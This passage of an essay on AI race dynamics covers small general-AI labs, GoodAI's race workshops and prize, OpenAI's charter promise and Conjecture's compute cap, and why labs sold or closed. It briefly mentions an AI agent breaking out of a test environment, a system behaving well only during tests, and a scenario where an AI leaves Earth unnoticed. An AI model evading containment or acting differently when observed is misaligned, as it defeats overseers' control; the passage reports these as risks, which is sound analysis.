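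Founders who call the race inevitable assume that it has already begun, and a new lab makes this more likely to be true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country may be justified in racing if a rival is certain to race, but that its own behaviour affects what its rivals do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

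Some arithmetic helps to show when founding a lab would reduce the risk. Suppose the existing labs have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and competition from a new lab raises this to 22%. The new lab is more careful, so if it wins, the chance is only 10%. If it wins with probability w, the overall risk is

22% − 12% × w,

which is below the original 20% only if w is more than about 17%. A lab with a 2% chance of winning can't justify itself this way. Even if its own AI were perfectly safe, it would do net harm by raising the others' risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

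A lab with a 2% chance of winning the race probably doesn't frighten its rivals much. Its research and former staff are likely to matter more than its place in the race. So the case for a small safety-minded lab depends mainly on whether others adopt its safety work, and on whether it also speeds them up.

A leading lab is a different case because it has more influence and adds more competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the number of racing labs affects the chance of catastrophe while AI takes over AI research. It assumes a 75% chance with three labs, and from that its model gives 53% for two labs and 81% for four or five. As the number of labs grows, each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

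Gan also asked what happens if one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing. The other two cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three accepted the same limit, the risk would fall to 6%. A careful third lab is therefore better than a reckless one. But 57% is still slightly worse than the 53% for two labs, so in this model it would have been better not to found the third lab. That difference depends on how the model divides the danger between labs.

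Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about careful entrants. They found that a public project that put safety before speed could make the race safer in some circumstances, and that a firm's credible commitment to caution should lead rivals to slow down too. A private lab will find it harder to make such a commitment credible because its investors may later want it to hurry.

Anthropic's record illustrates the difficulty. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* credited the company with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when it could have gained investment and attention. A critic whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later pushed the frontier without clearly acknowledging a change.

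A lab that needs the most capable models for its safety research has to stay close to the front, which is where an entrant adds danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Starting behind may make things worse, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make more unsafe choices.

It is still hard to say whether Anthropic made the race more dangerous, because that depends on what its founders would have done otherwise, which can't be learned from test scores. If Anthropic vanished, the gap between first and second place on the index mentioned earlier would shrink from three points to one, which would make the race more dangerous in the simple model. But if Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made OpenAI's lead much larger.

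Distrust also makes a race more dangerous. Nielsen, in *How AI Labs Proliferate*, jokes that there are 14 competing labs, somebody decides that none of them can be trusted with superintelligence, and soon there are 15. Founders who distrust the existing labs have high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, which makes everyone less careful. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place, under safety-conscious people who could take their time checking their work. A single lab would have removed the race, but it would have made everyone depend on the lab's owner, which in DeepMind's case was soon Google.

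### Are many developers safer than a few?

Ben Goertzel draws the opposite conclusion from the same distrust. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he argues that nobody, including himself, should control the first general AI, and that people should develop it openly, like Linux and the internet. He thinks any one faction able to capture such a system very probably will. His main evidence is OpenAI, where he thinks the nonprofit had no real power once the company's software began to work and investors' money took over.

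In 2026 he was setting up an organisation, OpenBGI, to put this into practice. A foundation would hold the open code and a mission that nobody could revoke, and a separate business would sell products built on the code. He admits that openness has risks but thinks that closed labs in a geopolitical arms race are much riskier.

Goertzel is mainly worried about concentrated power, while most models of racing are about accidents. Having many developers helps prevent concentrated power but may make an accident more likely. If each of three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 3%, and with 100 developers it is about 63%. Goertzel could reply that many developers would also find each other's mistakes and defend against a dangerous system. These protections work best if no system gets far ahead of the rest and defence is about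 as easy as attack.

The danger also depends on whether the labs are rivals or share their work. Gan found that if every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, the labs would slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created, because its findings would advance everyone's systems. In the three-lab example, this lowers the risk from 75% to about 6%.

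This is the best formal support for Goertzel's position, but the conditions are hard to meet. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the model leaves out people who would use the findings to do harm. And if only OpenBGI publishes, closed labs can use its discoveries while keeping their own secret.

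Goertzel thinks human-level AI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take three or four years, and he wants to "move rapidly" so that the first such system is open. Until the leading labs agree to share their work, OpenBGI is one more competitor trying to build it before they do.

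## What did small labs do to prevent a race?

GoodAI held workshops and offered a prize for ideas, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that got close to general AI first, and Conjecture asked governments to limit the compute that anyone could use. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these efforts has slowed any developer.

### GoodAI's workshops and roadmaps

GoodAI, Marek Rosa's company in Prague, planned to make races the subject of the second round of its public contest. To prepare, the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded, held a workshop at the company's head office on 29 May 2017. Six people took part, four of them from GoodAI. One of the others was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

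*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reports that the group expected the first general AI to improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Developers who believed this might see safety work as a delay that could let a rival get there first. The group used two kinds of roadmap to explore how that might happen. One was a timeline up to the arrival of general AI, showing the people, actions and risks that mattered at each stage. The other, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, started just after an imaginary company called C1 built the first general AI. It branched each time C1, a government or a rogue group made a decision, with the outcomes coloured green, orange or red.

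GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) describes three scenarios for C1. In the first, C1 knows that others are close behind, becomes anxious, releases its system before finishing the tests and loses control of it. If the system improves itself slowly enough, C1 and others may form a consortium and regain control.

In the second scenario, developers work hard on safety but keep most of their research private. They might learn to trust each other by cooperating on minor matters and eventually form a worldwide organisation, "United AI", to develop general AI jointly. Or they might stay secretive, which could lead to several competing general AIs or to a monopoly for C1. In one branch, C1 leaves Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

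The third scenario is a gradual change from narrow to general AI, in which companies build trust by regulating narrow AI first. GoodAI, which itself worked mostly on general AI, noted that this could leave out developers who did no work on narrow AI.

GoodAI concluded that cooperation was one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes. This is plausible, but the roadmap is not evidence for it, because GoodAI chose which decisions led to which outcomes. GoodAI also admitted that finding the right incentives to cooperate was still one of the biggest challenges. Finding them is most of the problem, since C1 hurries in the first scenario only because it expects the others to hurry.

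The Prague workshop's most practical idea was an "AI safety helpline", which would let any developer draw on safety research for free without revealing who they were or what they were building. For example, a secretive lab that found its system behaved well only during tests could get advice without showing other labs how much progress it had made. The idea is attractive because rivals wouldn't have to trust each other. But good advice would often depend on details that could identify the lab, and the advisers could not tell whether they were helping a careful developer or giving a reckless one the confidence to release its system. GoodAI doesn't seem to have set up the helpline.

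Afanasjeva and colleagues also warned that some kinds of cooperation might make AI less safe. They cited the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which developers who know each other's capabilities can have more reason to cut corners on safety.

A second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, was larger, and its participants were less sure that a race was bad. The 14 people there included Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported the view that competition helps people focus and brings out the best solutions, so it might be better to manage the race than to avoid it. GoodAI later renamed the contest round from "AI Race Avoidance" to "Solving the AI Race". The three also worried that alarming media coverage would lead to overregulation.

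The Tokyo group's best suggestion was probably to make coming second acceptable, which would lower the enmity in the race model. The group proposed that developers imagine they would not be the first to build general AI, and choose rules they could accept in that position. This is harder for a developer who knows it is ahead. The winner would also have to keep its promise to follow those rules after becoming much more powerful than everyone else, and the workshop left open how to ensure this.

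### The 2018 prize

The contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. In Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, the numbers are 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 entries. GoodAI's staff read them all and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. The judges, who included Rosa and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- impact, or how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity
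- feasibility
- acceptance, or how likely developers and others were to agree to it
- integrity, or how ethical it was, ideally without putting anyone at a disadvantage
- novelty

GoodAI paid $15,000 in prizes, $3,000 for each of three top entries and $2,000 for each of three runners-up. The top entries came from Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on a general AI inspired by biology; Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger; and Ehrik Aldana, who wrote about when countries would cooperate on AI. Turchin and Denkenberger described four types of approach to making all the world's AI safe: banning general AI, using the first superintelligence to prevent any others, having many AI systems police each other, and merging people with AI.

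The runners-up were David Klimek, a business consultant who wrote a framework for managing the risks; Gordon Worley, who proposed that developers set up an organisation to regulate themselves; and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, who proposed a guild of AI engineers.

GoodAI's results page lists Klimek as both a top winner and a runner-up. He was a runner-up, since the prizes add up to $15,000 only if he received the runner-up prize of $2,000. The biography under his name among the top winners is clearly Denkenberger's, so the heading is probably a mistake.

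The judges found that no entry offered a complete solution. Rosa said the next round would probably set measurable targets and test how robust the proposals were, but GoodAI's results page lists only two rounds. The company later moved to other work, including drones.

### What came of it

Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, and the journal published an expanded version of Turchin and Denkenberger's entry in 2019. GoodAI also invited the winners to discuss their ideas at a conference in Prague in August 2018.

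No developer seems to have adopted any of the six proposals. GoodAI originally planned a separate prize for "business acceptance", with industry leaders assessing the ten best entries. This would at least have shown whether any company was interested, but Rosa did not mention the prize when he announced the results.

GoodAI did reach people at the large labs. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, held a meeting on how to coordinate the development of general AI. Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part. Olga Afanasjeva, who directed GoodAI's contest, joined remotely and co-wrote the resulting paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, with Duettmann and others. The paper recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set a precedent for later cooperation, much as the Prague workshop had. It also suggested turning a race in capabilities into one in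 security, predictability and control.

Large labs have since begun to cooperate in roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems in 2025. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, announced an agreement to share safety information, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details are public. Nothing suggests that the labs got the idea from GoodAI, and starting small is an obvious way to build trust.

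GoodAI was trying to build general AI as fast as possible while it warned others about a race. The contest officially aimed to "speed up" the search for safe general AI, and the AI Roadmap Institute had the same mission. According to his biography in the 2018 announcement, Rosa worked daily on a general AI based on recursive self-improvement, the kind of system GoodAI thought could make its first builder impossible to catch.

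This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a developer may sincerely want everyone to slow down together but see no point in slowing down alone, and GoodAI was too far behind for its own pace to matter much. But none of its published roadmaps or workshop reports named a point at which GoodAI itself would stop. The $15,000 in prizes was also only 0.3% of the $5 million it had set aside for the whole contest, which suggests its priorities lay elsewhere.

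### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI did name a point at which it would stop competing. In April 2018, while GoodAI's contest was still open, OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and it published a charter that is still on its website. It wrote that it feared a race late in the development of general AI "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

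The charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI thought a careful rival was ahead and had a 60% chance of building such systems within two years, OpenAI would be expected to stop competing and offer help. In the race model, this should make the leader safer because its lead would grow.

The promise leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the charter gives no criteria for either. OpenAI also has to estimate the rival's chances of success, although rivals hide much of their progress. It can keep competing if it believes it is slightly ahead, and most companies in a close race could probably persuade themselves that they are.

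The charter also doesn't say whether OpenAI would have to stop training new models, stop selling the old ones, or both. In 2018 OpenAI could have stopped by moving its researchers to another project, but it now has customers, and investors who expect a return. If OpenAI helped the rival by lending it chips, the rival might use them to go faster rather than to test more.

The largest gap is that the promise applies only to careful rivals. If the leader is reckless, OpenAI has no obligation to stop and might feel that it has to hurry. This limit is understandable, since helping a reckless developer could make things worse, but it excludes the most dangerous kind of race.

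American competition law is another obstacle. Felstead argues that the risk of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even where the public would benefit. Agreements to limit output or divide a market are among those likely to raise concerns, and an agreement in which one of the largest AI companies withdraws in favor of another could look like either.

### What became of the promise

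The promise survived OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) reported a similar commitment to Delaware's attorney general.

It is unclear how far this binds OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the reorganisation, welcomed the renewed commitment but said that it would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The attorneys general could probably act if OpenAI withdrew the charter. They seem much less likely to ask a court to order OpenAI to help a competitor, especially since OpenAI decides which competitors qualify.

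OpenAI's leaders now talk about cooperation differently. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles without mentioning the charter's promise to stop competing. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the charter does, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead, but it is a prediction rather than a commitment.

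In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual progress report that it still held to the promise, and to describe how it was preparing to keep it. The question has become less hypothetical because Anthropic, which says it puts safety first, narrowly led OpenAI in model scores in November. That lead doesn't show that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building general AI within two years, but OpenAI has never said what evidence would show this.

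That September, Altman also began to call for a joint slowdown. He backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Altman suggested in an interview with Fortune that a plan might come soon, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Later that month, he asked the UN Security Council for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

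On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

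They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and every lab could use the same text. But labs also train their models to carry out tasks, so two models with the same perplexity might differ a lot in how well they can break into a computer. A model also gets a better score on text from its training data.

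*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which researchers can at least partly test. OpenAI also said that it paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment.

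OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that a lab that pauses alone falls behind. In 2018, however, it had said it would drop out of the race without asking for anything in return.

### Conjecture's appeal to governments

Conjecture, the London company behind cognitive emulation, thought voluntary promises would not be enough. In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, Andrea Miotti, who led its policy work, co-wrote two papers on what governments should do instead. With Akash Wasil, he called for a worldwide cap on the compute used to train any single AI system. With Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, he described a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

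The member governments would prohibit everyone else from doing this work and would share the benefits of the consortium's research. Companies could go on making narrow AI. The consortium could also shut down AI development or a released model in an emergency.

The cap was on compute because compute is easier to monitor than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a lab could stay under the cap and build a system that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies.

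A single consortium would also concentrate power, which is what Ben Goertzel and other supporters of open development fear most. Any country that stayed outside it could continue the race. The paper on the consortium deliberately left aside the hardest question, whether governments would agree to such a ban.

The cap would have suited Conjecture, since cognitive emulation was likely to be slower than its competitors' methods, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

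Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, in 2023, and it became the main group doing this political work. In 2024 it published a plan to prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years while countries built the institutions to control it. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a lot of support for a small group, but still far short of a treaty. The compute thresholds in American state laws and the EU's AI Act only determine which developers have extra duties, and none of these laws bans training runs above a certain size.

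### Who had to agree, and who would have enforced it

| Approach | Who had to agree | What would have enforced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoodAI's alliance of developers | Every serious developer, including unknown ones | Trust, reputation and a share of the benefits |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing | OpenAI, and the rival if it was to receive help | OpenAI's board, and since 2025 possibly two attorneys general |
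| Conjecture's compute cap and consortium | Every country able to train advanced AI | National laws, inspections and control over chips |

GoodAI's approach was the weakest because it needed nearly everyone to agree and had no way to enforce the agreement. A developer could join the alliance, learn what the others were doing and leave when it got ahead. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 has the same problem until somebody decides who will check that labs follow the limits and what happens to a lab that breaks them.

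Conjecture had the best answer on enforcement, since governments can close a data centre. But the countries with the most advanced AI would have to give up the most, and Conjecture, a company of a few dozen people, had little to offer them in return. Campaigning, which doesn't require a lab, was probably the only way it could have had much influence.

OpenAI's promise was the only one of the three that a lab could mostly carry out by itself. OpenAI could also have strengthened the promise without anyone else's consent, by letting outside experts decide when a rival qualified and by writing the promise into its legal documents. This would have been easiest in 2018, before OpenAI had shareholders who could object.

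## Why did most of them sell, change course or close?

Most small general-AI labs sold, changed course or closed because they could no longer pay for research that earned little. Large neural networks also made competing more expensive. Some founders came to think other work mattered more.

| Lab | Founded | Main money | What happened, and when | Latest known position, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
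| Webmind | 1997 | Investors | Ran out of money in 2001 | Closed |
| Novamente and OpenCog | 2001 and 2008 | Contracts and donations, later a token sale | Missed its 2019–2021 date for human-level AI | Work continues under the name Hyperon |
| Cycorp | 1994 (project began in 1984) | A research consortium, then contracts | Founder Doug Lenat died in 2023 | No sale or closure announced |
| Numenta | 2005 | Its founders | Began selling software to speed up language models in 2023 | Brain research continues at a separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project |
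| Vicarious | 2010 | Venture capital, about $250 million | Alphabet bought it in 2022 and split it | Absorbed |
| Maluuba | 2011 | Venture capital | Microsoft bought it in 2017 | Absorbed |
| GoodAI | 2014 | Its founder | Moved to language-model agents and games, then drones in 2025 | Seeking partners to test a drone |
| Imbue | 2021 | Venture capital, over $200 million | Turned from training its own models to coding tools | Independent |
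| Adept | 2022 | Venture capital, about $415 million | Amazon hired its leaders and licensed its technology in 2024 | Founding team gone |
| Inflection | 2022 | Venture capital, about $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its technology in 2024 | Sells AI to businesses |
| Keen Technologies | 2022 | Venture capital, $20 million | Richard Sutton left in July 2026 | Independent |
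| Conjecture | 2022 | Venture capital, about $10 million in its first year | Turned to products; its chief executive announced the end in March 2026 | Closed or closing |

Only Keen and OpenCog's successors are still clearly trying to build general AI, though the Thousand Brains Project has a similar long-term aim. These are also some of the best-known and best-funded labs. The table probably understates how many labs closed, because it would miss a two-person project that quietly stopped in 2012.

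### Running out of money

Webmind is the clearest case of a lab that ran out of money, since it failed soon after the dot-com boom that had funded it ended. Its co-founder, Ben Goertzel, started Novamente the same year, so he hadn't lost interest in general AI. Large neural networks only succeeded a decade later, so they can't have caused the failure.

Trouble raising money can affect a lab's work long before the money runs out. In November 2022, eight months after it started, Conjecture wrote that raising money from the usual funders of alignment research had taken far more of its senior staff's time than expected. For a few months it had also tailored its research so those funders could follow it more easily, which slowed the work. It concluded that these funders couldn't support its plans, and that it should have built products and approached venture capitalists sooner. The timing was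 also bad because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that month. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a large donor to AI safety. He was also one of Conjecture's investors, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous assessment of the company.

Labs that wanted to train leading models needed much more money. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $4.3 million. Its estimates for 2023 were $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the cost of training leading models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that could just afford one leading model would need nearly six times as much money two years later.

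GoodAI's original $10 million would have paid for training GPT-3 twice, or for about an eighth of GPT-4's training. Adept, a San Francisco lab that built AI to operate a computer for its user, raised about $415 million. That would have covered training GPT-4 five times or Gemini Ultra twice, with little left for salaries or failed experiments.

Inflection doesn't fit this explanation so well. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft. Inflection had planned to use 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour each, running them all would cost about $385 million a year, so the new money would have paid for the chips for a little over three years. The lab had not run out of money, but its personal assistant was free to use, and it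 would have had to raise much more to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

### When larger networks overtook a lab's method

GoodAI is an example of a lab whose method fell behind. It used to teach a machine one skill after another, but now it starts with language models, which have already learned many skills from text.

Even Goertzel, a long-standing critic of relying on language models, now uses them. His group's OmegaClaw is a language-model agent with parts of Hyperon added for long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. He still thinks language models should be only one component of a general AI. He wrote in 2026 that ten times as much training compute now gives only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He gave no source for this, and the leading models have continued to improve quickly. Even if he is right, that would not show that the older methods work better.

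Adept used much the same method as the large labs, so its method was not the problem, but it had far less money. Two of its founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer, and the lab kept using transformers after they left early on.

Imbue, originally called Generally Intelligent, had a similar difficulty. In 2023 it raised $200 million to develop AI models that could reason. It trained a model with 70 billion parameters, then turned to software that helps programmers manage coding agents, which can run on other companies' models. This was probably sensible, since Imbue could use better models than it could afford to train, but it made the company a customer of the large labs.

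Cycorp is the best counterexample, because it stayed open after language models overtook its method. A company funded by contracts can survive without the best route to general AI as long as clients will pay for what it has, and some clients value reasoning they can check.

### When large companies took the staff

A large company can get a small lab's staff by buying the lab, as Microsoft did with the Canadian company Maluuba in January 2017. Since 2024, some large companies have instead used hire-and-license deals, in which they offer jobs to the founders and most of the researchers and pay the lab to use its technology. The lab continues to exist, usually under new leaders, and can use the fee to repay investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team they funded. The large company avoids taking on the lab's debts and unwanted products, and may hope to avoid a merger review.

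Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million in March 2024, most of it for a licence. Inflection had roughly 70 employees, so this was about $9 million per employee. The total was less than half of what Inflection had raised, though the lab also kept whatever it hadn't spent.

Amazon reached a similar deal with Adept three months later, reportedly for about $330 million, or four-fifths of what Adept had raised. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its models. Its chief executive, David Luan, went on to run an AGI lab at Amazon. He has presumably left since, because Goertzel lists the head of Amazon's AGI lab among recent departures.

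In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

These deals explain how a lab ended better than they explain why its founders agreed to them. If Adept's founders had refused Amazon, they would have had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars more to compete with companies like it. A deal of this kind doesn't explain what happened to GoodAI, because no large company bought it or is known to have hired most of its researchers. Keen lost Sutton and Khurram Javed, but they left to start another small lab.

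### Vicarious: a sale in two parts

Vicarious raised about $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). That is about $21 million a year over its twelve years, several times Cyc's annual cost.

Vicarious's founders had set out to build human-level AI, but by 2022 the company was offering robots as a service, for jobs too varied for ordinary automation. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* quotes Vicarious's description of itself as "a turnkey robotics solutions integrator". The company had therefore changed its business before Alphabet bought it, though some of its researchers may still have been pursuing the original goal.

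Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that wanted to make industrial robots cheaper and easier to use, bought Vicarious. Intrinsic announced that Scott Phoenix, Vicarious's chief executive, would join it with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, and that Dileep George, the other founder, would go to DeepMind with a smaller team. In his AI newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the deal slightly strange for a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence (Clark 2022, *Import AI 293*).

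The split made sense for Alphabet. Intrinsic could use a robotics business with customers but had less use for research on how the brain's cortex works. DeepMind was one of the few places where that research might be welcome.

Alphabet did not disclose what it paid for Vicarious, so it is hard to say whether the sale was a success or a rescue. If the price was less than $250 million, some investors probably lost money. No public evidence shows that Vicarious was about to run out of money, although its investors would have wanted a sale or a stock-market listing eventually.

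Intrinsic later joined Google, where it will work closely with Google DeepMind and use Google's Gemini models, according to *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*. Vicarious had tried to find a more efficient alternative to large neural networks, and its robotics business is now part of a group that relies on them.

Goertzel reports that George now leads a research programme on general AI at the Astera Institute, which has committed over $1 billion to the work. George has worked towards much the same goal at four organisations, including Numenta. In his case, a change in the founder's interests therefore doesn't explain the sale very well.

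### GoodAI: from general AI to drones

Marek Rosa founded GoodAI to develop general AI after his game Space Engineers succeeded, but he now lists his games first when he describes his work. In a biography on his blog, in *Prometheus* (Rosa, 2025), he lists a sequel to Space Engineers, the software it runs on, a game called AI People, and autonomous agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. He wants the agents to control both characters in games and swarms of drones.

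The drone project, Prometheus, began as a four-month sprint by four engineers. They built two prototype drones and a dock where a drone could land and recharge itself. In November 2025 GoodAI announced it would turn the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and began looking for a chief executive to raise money for it.

The drone's software gives a language model a text description of what the camera sees, along with the goal, such as searching a floor for people. The model outputs a simple command, such as taking off, turning or moving to a point. A separate controller runs the motors to carry out the command, while other software maps the room and keeps the drone away from obstacles.

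GoodAI advertised the drones for places with no radio signal, but the first prototypes needed a signal because their language model ran in the cloud. Rosa acknowledged this when a reader asked, and said the company was working on a smaller model that would run on the drone. Flights were also short, and the drones had trouble with glass and very narrow corridors. GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June and said it could explore and scan without a signal. The company was then looking for partners to test it, including fire brigades, builders and industrial inspectors.

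Some of the proposed uses are military. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025) lists "defense and logistics in contested or jammed environments" alongside search and rescue and pipe and tunnel inspection. The June 2026 announcement did not mention defence, but it sought partners in critical infrastructure security and called this level of autonomy strategically important for Europe.

In August 2017 GoodAI signed an open letter urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". By GoodAI's count, 116 other AI companies also signed. Its current drones are consistent with that position, because a drone that maps a building or carries supplies is not a weapon, and GoodAI has not announced an armed version.

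Still, much of what makes these drones useful would also be useful in an armed one. Finding a person in a dark building without a pilot or a signal is hard, and the task is the same whether the next step is to call a paramedic or to attack. GoodAI is also considering licensing its software for other manufacturers' drones, which would give it less control over how people use them. It could publish a rule against arming the drones and include it in its contracts, but neither announcement mentions such a rule or the 2017 letter.

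Two of the explanations fit GoodAI. Language models overtook its original method, and Rosa became more interested in what those models could do in games and drones. There is no sign that he ran out of money, since he says more than 100 people work with him across his projects. He describes all of this as part of a long-term plan to strengthen civilisation. But using a language model to control a drone is very different from trying to invent a general learning algorithm, and building general AI no longer looks like GoodAI's main work.

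### Conjecture: from research to products to campaigning

Conjecture began turning to products within months of its founding. By November 2022 it had a product team, separately branded as Lemma Labs, that planned to build many demonstrations quickly and see which ones people liked. Conjecture promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products. The founders held most of the voting shares and controlled the board, so investors could not have forced this decision on them. They needed money for research and thought products would help bring it in.

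One of Conjecture's early products was Verbalize, which turned speech into text. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* estimated that a third of the staff were working on products, and described Verbalize as easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. Its two anonymous authors also worried that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They admitted that they had not compared the products in detail, and they may have had interests of their own, but the worry was reasonable, because a third of a staff of about 22 is roughly seven people, which is a lot for a small lab to divert from alignment.

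Cognitive emulation, Conjecture's plan for AI that works in steps people can follow, seemed to remove this conflict. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that the 20-person company was "all in" on the idea and had its first business customers. He argued that businesses and safety researchers both wanted a system that does exactly what they ask. Such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

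This was a good sales argument, and it might have let a safety company support itself. But a company could build a system that reliably follows a business's instructions without learning how to control a superintelligence. Leahy himself called control a smaller problem than alignment, which he said nobody had solved.

This work led to Tactics, a tool for writing software that uses language models and lets people review each step. In December 2024 Conjecture was showing people how to build small games with it. Simple games are a sensible way to teach a programming tool, but they give little evidence about whether cognitive emulation could work for alignment research.

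In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the chief executive, announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a campaign group he had previously advised. This was a much larger change than switching technical plans, but it had developed over years. Conjecture at first doubted that it could do much about coordination between developers. It had changed its mind by November 2022, partly because other alignment labs were keener to cooperate than it had expected. Leahy later spent much of his time urging governments to act.

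Conjecture is therefore the best example of a founder changing strategy, although money had influenced the company's decisions from the start. If Leahy thought governments had to stop the race before any slow technical method could matter, leaving to campaign for that was consistent with his view. His departure also implied that he did not think the company he had built was the best way to reduce the danger.

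Some of these labs ended for reasons other than a change of strategy. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost 40 years, until his death, and Goertzel was still trying to build general AI 25 years after Webmind failed.

### How the long survivors lasted

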